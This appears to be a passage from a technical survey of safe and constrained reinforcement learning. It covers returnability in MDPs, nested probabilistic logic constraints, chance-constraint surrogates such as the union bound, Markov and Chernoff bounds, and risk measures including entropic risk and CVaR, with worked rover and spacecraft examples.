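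The theorem has two parts. First, in any single environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, because one can set $R(s,a)=R^{\Diamond}(s,a,P)$. Second, no ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The second part is true almost by definition, since a vacuous modal reward is one that some ordinary reward can replace in every environment. The first part matters more here because, once the transition probabilities are fixed, the expected modal reward is linear in the occupancy measure and so passes the two-policy test.

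Skalse and Abate object that a designer would have to list by hand every state from which return is possible, which requires a model of the environment. However, an agent can also learn what is possible. In the method they sketch, it learns one value function for the main task and another for each thing it should remain able to do, such as returning. It learns the latter with an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of returning while the agent does something else. The reward for the main task then depends on these estimates. For returning, they suggest

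$$R(s,a,s')\,\tanh V_{\text{return}}(s'),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $V_{\text{return}}$ is the highest discounted value an agent can get if it earns 1 each time it enters the start.

They did not implement the method, and this reward has weaknesses. If every step has a negative reward, for instance because it uses energy, dead ends become attractive because the reward there is zero. The formula also barely penalises states from which return is unlikely. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent, once back at the start, can re-enter it at every step. A state with a 2% chance of immediate return and otherwise no way back has $V_{\text{return}}\approx2$, so the agent keeps 96% of its reward. Finally, the value estimates converge only if the agent keeps exploring everywhere, which is impossible without resets if it can get stuck.

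### When some policy could return

Let $v(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the start from $s$ under any policy. It is 1 at the start, and elsewhere it is the smallest non-negative solution of

$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Suppose a rover leaves its base for a plain, from which it can always drive back. Next to the plain is a valley. In the valley the rover can wait or try to climb out, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise wrecks the rover. Then $v$ is 1 at the base and on the plain, 0.8 in the valley and 0 after a wreck. If the rover must always be able to return with certainty, the requirement is

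$$\sum_{s:\,v(s)<1}\ \sum_a d(s,a)=0.$$

This is state avoidance, which is linear in the occupancy measure. The history doesn't matter, because $v$ depends only on the current state. If returning takes fuel, the state has to include the fuel level.

With a threshold below 1, the same rule can forbid the rover from attempting the return it is meant to keep possible. If a return probability of 0.8 is enough, the rover may enter the valley and wait there forever, but it may not try to climb out, because it could end up wrecked, with a return probability of 0.

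### Returning from an unknown environment

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) avoid this problem by checking at only one moment whether the agent can return. Most algorithms for exploring an unknown environment assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel instead assume that someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it switches to a separate return policy. Exploration is $\delta$-safe if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$.

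If recall happens with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the state at recall is distributed according to the discounted occupancy measure. With known transition probabilities, the constraint is therefore

$$\sum_{s,a}d_\gamma(s,a)\,v(s)\ge\delta,$$

which is an ordinary expected-cost constraint. It allows low return probabilities in some states if they are high in others. With $\delta=0.95$, the rover can spend a quarter of its discounted time in the valley if it spends the rest where return is certain.

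When the environment is unknown, deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. A way back must exist, and the agent must also know it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way back is equally likely to lead through either of two states, and the agent cannot tell which. Each case has a return policy, but no single policy works in both.

Averaging over the possible environments does not solve this. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets home with probability 1, whereas its actual probability of getting home is only 1/2.

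Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the true return probability. They first compute the best return policy for this bound and then solve a constrained MDP with the occupancy measure as the variable. The resulting policy is safe if the agent's beliefs about the environment are right, but it can be too cautious. In one grid example, the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two.

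Another experiment simulated a rover on a map of two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up. The table shows how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map in 15,000 steps.

| Required return probability | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. This result comes from only one simulated area, but the safety constraint also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

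Later work reduced the computation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes that nearby states are similarly safe. The agent starts from a set of states and actions known to be safe and expands it step by step, with guarantees about its ability to return that are similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's. Returnability is still somewhat separate from other safety constraints. Wachi and colleagues mention it in their survey but leave it out of their theory of how the common formulations relate.

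### When the agent's own policy has to return

Under the other meaning of "able", a rover breaks the rule if it could return but never would. Suppose a rover drives from its base to a crater, where it either drills or takes photographs, each with probability 1/2. It then drives to a depot, and from there either to the base or back to the crater. Whenever the rover is at the depot, the rule requires it to go to the base next with probability at least 1/2.

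Suppose a rover at the depot must have some chance of returning to the base, after every history that can occur. One rover tosses a coin to choose between the base and the crater. Another goes to the base if it has just drilled and to the crater if it has just taken photographs. Both have the same time-indexed occupancy measure, since each goes to the base from half of its visits to the depot. The first rover meets the requirement, but the second doesn't, because it has no chance of going to the base after taking photographs. The requirement is therefore not a function of the occupancy measure, which determines only the average return probability at the depot.

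If the rover may use only stationary policies, the probability of returning from the depot is the same after every history. The rule is then a linear constraint, because it requires the action "go to the base" to account for at least half of the depot's occupancy. If returning takes several steps, the return probability involves products of action probabilities, so the constraint is generally nonlinear.

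A requirement could also concern what the rover would do in places it never visits, for example if someone carried it there. Even the trajectory distribution does not determine this. Subramani and colleagues point out that two policies can be identical except in states that neither ever reaches. An objective that distinguishes them has to refer to the policy itself.

### Nested probability bounds

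Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a branching-time logic that can put one probability bound inside another. The depot rule becomes

$$\mathbb P_{\ge1}\big(\mathsf G\,(\text{depot}\to\mathbb P_{\ge1/2}(\mathsf X\,\text{base}))\big).$$

The inner bound concerns the possible continuations from a given point, and the outer bound requires the inner bound to hold throughout almost every run. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways to interpret such formulas in an MDP. In model checking, each probability operator can have its own policy. If the inner operator uses the policy most likely to return, the formula means that some policy could return. In synthesis, a single policy has to satisfy the whole formula, so the agent's own policy must return.

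When a return has no deadline, the size of the inner threshold can stop mattering. Suppose the agent's probability of eventually returning must be at least $p>0$ at every point of almost every run. Then it must return with probability one, however small $p$ is, because in almost every run that never returns, the probability of a future return approaches zero, which would violate the bound. With a deadline, the size of the threshold matters. Bordais and colleagues give the example of requiring that the probability of reaching a good state within five steps always be at least 0.95. A robot one step from home can meet this requirement by going home with probability 0.46 at every step.

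Nested bounds can also favour a more dangerous policy. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which at least 7/12 of runs must always stay in states where the probability of avoiding disaster is at least 7/12. The following choice uses the same numbers.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible next states | Safe (1/2) or a 50% risk of disaster (1/2) | Safe (2/3) or certain disaster (1/3) |
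| Probability of avoiding disaster | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Runs that always stay in acceptable states | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Only the second option satisfies the formula, although it leads to disaster more often. Under the formula, a state with a 50% risk counts as a failure, just as certain disaster does, so a policy does better by concentrating the risk in fewer runs. Ohlmann and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid. The robot that did best on the nested formula entered fewer high-risk states, but its average risk of reaching an unsafe state was higher.

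### How hard such policies are to find

The difficulty depends strongly on which policies the agent may use. The table shows results that Bordais and colleagues prove or collect for a version of PCTL that can also compare probabilities with each other. The last column is for rules like the five-step one, which must always hold and depend only on a fixed number of future steps.

| Policies | General formulas | Fixed look-ahead |
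|---|---|---|
| Stationary, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stationary, randomised | Exponential time | Polynomial memory |
| History-dependent, deterministic | Undecidable | Doubly exponential time |
| History-dependent, randomised | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable policy exists. For rules with a fixed look-ahead and no nested bounds or strict inequalities, a procedure can eventually confirm that no policy works, but it may run forever if one does. The undecidability proof encodes a simple computer in an MDP, so the hardest cases may have little in common with a rule about returning home.

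Sources disagree about whether plain PCTL with randomised history-dependent policies is decidable. Bordais and colleagues report that it is undecidable. Ohlmann and colleagues call it undecidable in their introduction but list it as unknown in a table, because the known proofs use slightly richer logics.

Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm for a restricted class of nested formulas. It finds a policy that satisfies the formula whenever some policy would still satisfy it with all its probability bounds raised slightly, a condition similar to Slater's. As written, the algorithm stops only when it finds a policy, so it cannot show that none exists. The class also excludes "eventually". A designer can require that the agent probably avoids danger until it is home, but the agent can meet this requirement by waiting somewhere safe forever.

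### Remembering the past and planning the future

The augmentation theorem does not cover these requirements, because they are not expected values of a function of the trajectory. The same run, with photographs and then a drive to the crater, complies under the first rover's policy and breaks the rule under the second's. Even so, keeping the whole history in the state can help. If the agent must have a return probability of at least $p$ within a deadline at every point, the requirement is

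$$\sum_{h'\text{ extends }h\text{ and returns in time}}\Pr{}^{\pi}(h')\ \ge\ p\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h,$$

where each $h'$ lasts until the deadline. For a finite horizon these inequalities are linear in the trajectory distribution, but their number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

If only some of the runs have to comply, the requirement is not convex even with the full history. Suppose that in at least half of the runs, the rover must have a return probability of at least 3/4 on its first visit to the depot. A rover that returns only after drilling complies, and so does one that returns only after taking photographs. If a coin toss at the start decides between these two policies, the return probability is 1/2 after either activity, and no run complies.

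This assumes that the history contains only states and actions. If it also contains the result of the coin toss, the return probability is 0 or 1 in each run, and half of the runs comply. The rover behaves identically under both definitions of the history. A designer who uses such a rule must therefore specify whether the agent's private memory counts as part of the history.

Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm gives the agent a memory of promises about the future rather than a record of the past. Each promise is a minimum probability for one temporal condition in the formula. The agent divides each promise among the possible next states, much as McMahan's algorithm divides its reward demands, but the formula's inner bounds also restrict the division. For example, if the promise is 0.8, two next states are equally likely and the formula requires at least 0.7 everywhere, the agent can promise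 0.9 and 0.7 but not 1 and 0.6.

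## Substitutes that need no extra memory

A designer who does not want to add memory to the state can replace a requirement with an easier one that implies it. If this surrogate constraint depends only on the occupancy measure, policies A (repeat), B (toss again) and C (do the opposite) either all satisfy it or all violate it. Accepting them is therefore safe only if all three meet the original requirement.

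### The union bound and Markov's inequality

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run and $C\ge0$ its total cost. If anything goes wrong, $N$ is at least 1, and if the total reaches $k$, then $C/k$ is at least 1. Taking expectations gives

$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N],\qquad \Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}.$$

The first inequality is the union bound and the second is Markov's inequality. Both right-hand sides are linear in the occupancy measure.

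| Event | A | B | C | Bound for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risky step | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost of 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The union bound is exact for C, which never takes two risks in one run. Markov's inequality is exact for A, whose runs cost either 0 or 2. No function of the occupancy measure could give a smaller upper bound that is valid for all three policies.

Suppose the total cost may reach 25 in at most 1% of runs. Markov's inequality guarantees this if the expected cost is at most 0.25. A looser limit on expected cost would not be enough, because a policy could put all its cost into slightly more than 1% of runs, each costing 25. But most policies spread their costs more evenly. If each of 100 steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.15, the total reaches 25 in only about 0.6% of runs. This meets the requirement, but the expected cost is 15, which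 is 60 times the limit.

### Risk allocation for spacecraft

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses the union bound to turn a joint limit $\Delta$ on the probability of failure into the constraint $\mathbb{E}[N]\le\Delta$. The goal was to let spacecraft make the kind of decisions that ground operators made for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each rover entered the atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct its course by checking that a safe landing was at least 91% likely for Spirit and 96% likely for Opportunity.

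The engineering magazine Tech Briefs calls the key idea "risk allocation". The planner divides the permitted risk among the time steps, giving each its own limit. Since only the sum of these limits is fixed, the planner can allow most of the risk where it improves the plan most, for example in a narrow gap between two obstacles.

Ono and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe step, solve the problem by dynamic programming and adjust $\lambda$ until the risk is within the limit. This typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. They tested the method on a path-planning problem with 50 steps, using 10,000 simulated runs for each limit.

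| Permitted risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps per 100 runs | 8.70 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Share of runs that failed | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The union bound explains only the gap between the last two rows. The rest comes mainly from using a single deterministic policy, which may not be able to use exactly the permitted risk. The failure rate for the strictest limit is imprecise, since 0.06% of 10,000 runs is only six failures.

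In a simulated Mars landing with the failure probability limited to 0.1%, the policy's was 0.016%. At a penalty of about 800, the best landing target switched from one site to another, and no penalty gave a risk in between. Randomising between the two sites would use the full 0.1%, but by the paper's error bound it would shorten the rover's expected drive of 645 metres by at most 0.67 metres. If failure depends only on the final landing position, the union bound is exact, because a lander touches down only once.

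### How much reward the union bound loses

Ono and colleagues argue that the union bound is only slightly conservative. If failures at different steps are independent, the gap between the bound and the true probability of failure is of order $\Delta^2$. For example, with many steps and a limit of 10%, the true probability is about 9.5%.

However, a policy can come close to its risk limit and still earn far less than the best policy. In the earlier example, each of two risky actions earns 1, and the chance of taking any risk must not exceed 0.19. The union bound limits the expected number of risks to 0.19, so the agent earns at most 0.19. It can earn this by taking only the first risk, with probability 0.19, which makes the bound exact. The best memoryless policy earns 0.20, and the best policy with memory earns 0.38. With 100 steps instead of two, an agent with memory could earn 19 by taking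 all 100 risks in the same 19% of runs, while the union bound would still limit the reward to 0.19.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general limit on this loss. If a run of $n$ steps fails with probability at most $\delta$, each step is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $n\delta$. The union bound permits only $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the stricter limit, loosening it to $n\delta$ raises the reward by at most

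$$(n-1)\,\lambda\,\delta.$$

In the example $\lambda=1$, so the loss with memory equals this bound. Chen and colleagues write the bound in terms of the share of safe steps and approximate it for long runs by $\hat\lambda\delta$. The length of the run does not appear explicitly in this approximation but can still affect it, because their multiplier $\hat\lambda$ equals $n\lambda$ and can grow with the length.

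Schmid and colleagues compared their exact method with the union bound in a simulation where a vehicle's lowest-cost states were unsafe. With a required safety probability of 0.6, the average cost was 4,122 for the exact method and 5,822 for the union bound. At 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. In their fishing example, no policy meets the limit that the union bound gives. The stock almost never recovers from a collapse, so a collapse 20 steps before the end counts as about 20 failures. A limit of 0.25 expected failures allows such a collapse in only about 1.25% of runs.

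Chen and colleagues also train a memoryless policy, but on the true probability, using a policy gradient that scores each simulated run by whether all of it was safe. They tested it on a lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout the flight in 95% of runs. Without a constraint, 84.3% of runs were safe. A limit on expected unsafe steps raised this to 89.0%, and the basic version of their method reached 93.3% with a similar reward. An improved version reached 95.3%. A surrogate's guarantee holds only if the trained policy satisfies the surrogate. The agent at 89.0% cannot have met the union-bound limit, because at least 95% of its runs would then have been safe.

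Discounting makes the surrogate much stricter. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, show that an agent stays safe up to time $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(S_t\in U)\ \le\ \gamma^T(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

If the agent spends at most a fraction $\delta(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ of its discounted time in unsafe states, its probability of entering one by step $T$ is at most $\delta$. This is because each step up to $T$ has a weight of at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, so the probabilities of being unsafe at those steps add up to at most $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the cap is about 0.02% for $T=100$ and about 0.000002% for $T=1{,}000$. It does not guarantee safety after step $T$.

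If a budget must hold in every run, tightening it can lose an unlimited amount of reward, because the optimal value can jump as the budget changes.

### Exponential penalties

Applying Markov's inequality to $e^{\theta C}$ instead of $C$, for some $\theta>0$, gives the Chernoff bound:

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le e^{-\theta k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big].$$

With $e^\theta=10$, a run with a total cost of 0, 1 or 2 has a penalty of 1, 10 or 100. The average penalties are 50.5 under A, 30.25 under B and 10 under C. Dividing these by 100 bounds the chance of a total cost of 2 at 0.505, 0.3025 and 0.10. The true chances are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Taken together, these bounds are much better than a bound of 1/2 for all three.

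The average penalty is not a function of the occupancy measure, but because past costs only multiply it, an agent can minimise it without memory. For a run of $H$ steps without discounting, dynamic programming on the original states is enough:

$$W_t(s)=\min_a\ e^{\theta c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s'),\qquad W_H(s)=1.$$

Researchers usually report the entropic risk, $\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$, which has the same units as the cost. It is 1.70 for A, 1.48 for B and 1 for C. It approaches the expected cost as $\theta$ approaches 0 and the worst possible cost as $\theta$ grows. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that the expectation and the entropic risk are the only risk measures of the total cost that have such a recursion.

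An exponential penalty removes the need for memory only if it is the agent's whole objective. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can then take a risk that earns 1 and costs 1. If the penalty is 10 raised to the total cost, the risk raises it by 9 when the first cost was 0 and by 90 when it was 1. If the average penalty may be at most 10, an agent that remembers the first cost takes the risk whenever that cost was 0, and earns 0.5 on average. An agent without memory can take the risk only with probability 1/11. The designer could avoid memory by counting rewards as negative costs in the exponent, but then rewards can make up for harm.

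It is also hard to choose $\theta$. In the two-step example, a larger base always gives a better bound, because no run costs more than 2. In the 100-step example, a larger base can make the bound much worse. If each step costs 1 with probability 0.136, the bound on the chance of reaching a total cost of 25 is 1% with a base of 2.1, but about 5 billion with a base of 10, which is too large to be useful.

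Marthe and colleagues avoid choosing a single $\theta$ by computing the optimal policies for a range of values. There are only finitely many such policies, so one can evaluate each by the criterion that matters. They tested this on a shop managing its stock over ten steps and found 20 different policies. The table shows how many runs per million end with a profit at or below a threshold, given as a fraction of the highest achievable average profit.

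| Threshold | Best policy with memory | Best entropic policy | Highest average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 111 |
| 0.33 | 8.2 | 84 | 424 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 3,260 | 5,730 |

The entropic policies are much safer than the policy with the highest average profit, but memory reduces the risk by a further factor of 4 to 20. The shop's profit varies a lot from step to step, so it helps to know how much the shop has already earned. Marthe and colleagues note that the gap can be insignificant in tasks with rare rewards.

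With a discount factor, the cost at step $t$ has weight $\theta\gamma^t$ in the exponent, so the agent becomes less cautious at later steps and its best policy depends on the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weight falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 steps. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, therefore recommend undiscounted totals for processes that eventually end. With these totals, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal if the optimal value is finite.

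The average penalty can be infinite even if the expected cost is small. Suppose a machine incurs a cost of 1 per step and keeps running with probability 0.9 after each step. Its expected cost is 10, but the average penalty is infinite for any base of 10/9 or more, so the bound is useless.

Another way to get stationary policies is to apply the entropic risk again at every step:

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta V(S')}\big]\Big\}.$$

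For such recursive objectives, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal even among history-dependent ones. By Jensen's inequality, the recursive value is never lower than the entropic risk of the discounted total. For example, if the only cost comes at the next step and is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and $\gamma=1/2$, the entropic risk with base 10 is 0.74 and the recursive value is 0.85. Limiting the recursive value therefore guarantees the same limit on the entropic risk, but may exclude some policies that meet the entropic limit.

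### CVaR as a stand-in for a chance constraint

CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs, leads to another bound. For any $\eta<k$,

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]}{k-\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0$ the bound is Markov's inequality. With $\eta=1$ and $k=2$ it gives the exact values 1/2, 1/4 and 0 for A, B and C. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$ is below $k$, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula implies that some $\eta$ makes the right-hand side smaller than $1-\alpha$, so a limit on CVaR also limits the probability of failure.

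With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound above is never worse than the best exponential bound. Since $e^x\ge(1+x)^+$, the exponential bound for any $\theta$ is at least as large as the bound above with $\eta=k-1/\theta$. For the 100-step example, the table shows the highest per-step cost probability at which each method can guarantee that the total cost reaches 25 in at most 1% of runs.

| Method | Highest probability per step | Memory needed to optimise it |
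|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 15.6% | Running total |
| CVaR at the 99% level | 14.8% | Running total |
| Exponential bound, best $\theta$ | 13.6% | None, if it is the whole objective |
| Markov's inequality | 0.25% | None |

CVaR therefore saves no memory. Once the state includes the running total, the probability of failure is linear in the enlarged occupancy measure, while a constraint on CVaR is not convex. CVaR is still useful if it matters how far a run goes over budget. It can also make learning easier when costs are continuous, because $(C-\eta)^+$ has no jump at the threshold.

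The limit corresponding to the best exponential bound is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is at least as high as CVaR. As with CVaR, some researchers tried to compute EVaR by tracking a risk level instead of the running cost, but Hau and colleagues show that the published recursion gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Scanning over $\theta$ avoids this problem.

### A map of the formulations

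Wachi and colleagues list which of their seven constraint types convert into others. A conversion is exact if, for every constraint of the first type, some constraint of the second type allows the same policies. It is a conservative approximation if the second constraint allows only some of them. Two of the conversions they call exact do not meet this definition.

| From | To | According to the survey | With limits fixed in advance |
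|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Expected total cost | Exact | Exact |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each step | Exact | Conservative |
| Joint chance constraint | Expected cost at each step | Conservative | Conservative |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | Almost-sure limit at each step | Exact | Conservative |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, constant | The same, varying over time | Exact | Exact |

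A two-step example rules out an exact conversion in the second row. The steps have separate states, and the limit on the expected total is 1, so an agent may take a risk for certain at either step but not at both. Step limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow the agent to take both risks. Wachi and colleagues avoid this by setting each step's limit to the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, but their definition requires the limits to be part of the problem. The same two policies rule out an exact conversion in the fourth row, where the survey's proof sets the limit to the actual remaining budget, which depends on the run.

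The third row is correct, although the survey's proof concerns the expected total number of unsafe steps. A designer can get a limit for each step by dividing $\delta$ among the steps in advance. This is risk allocation with a fixed division, so it is stricter than the method of Ono and colleagues, which adapts the division to the task.

Wachi and colleagues call algorithms for step-by-step limits promising because such limits are easier to handle than cumulative ones. This is true of limits fixed in advance. But to enforce an almost-sure budget without ruling out policies that meet it, an agent has to track how much of the budget it has used, so it needs the same memory as in Sauté RL.
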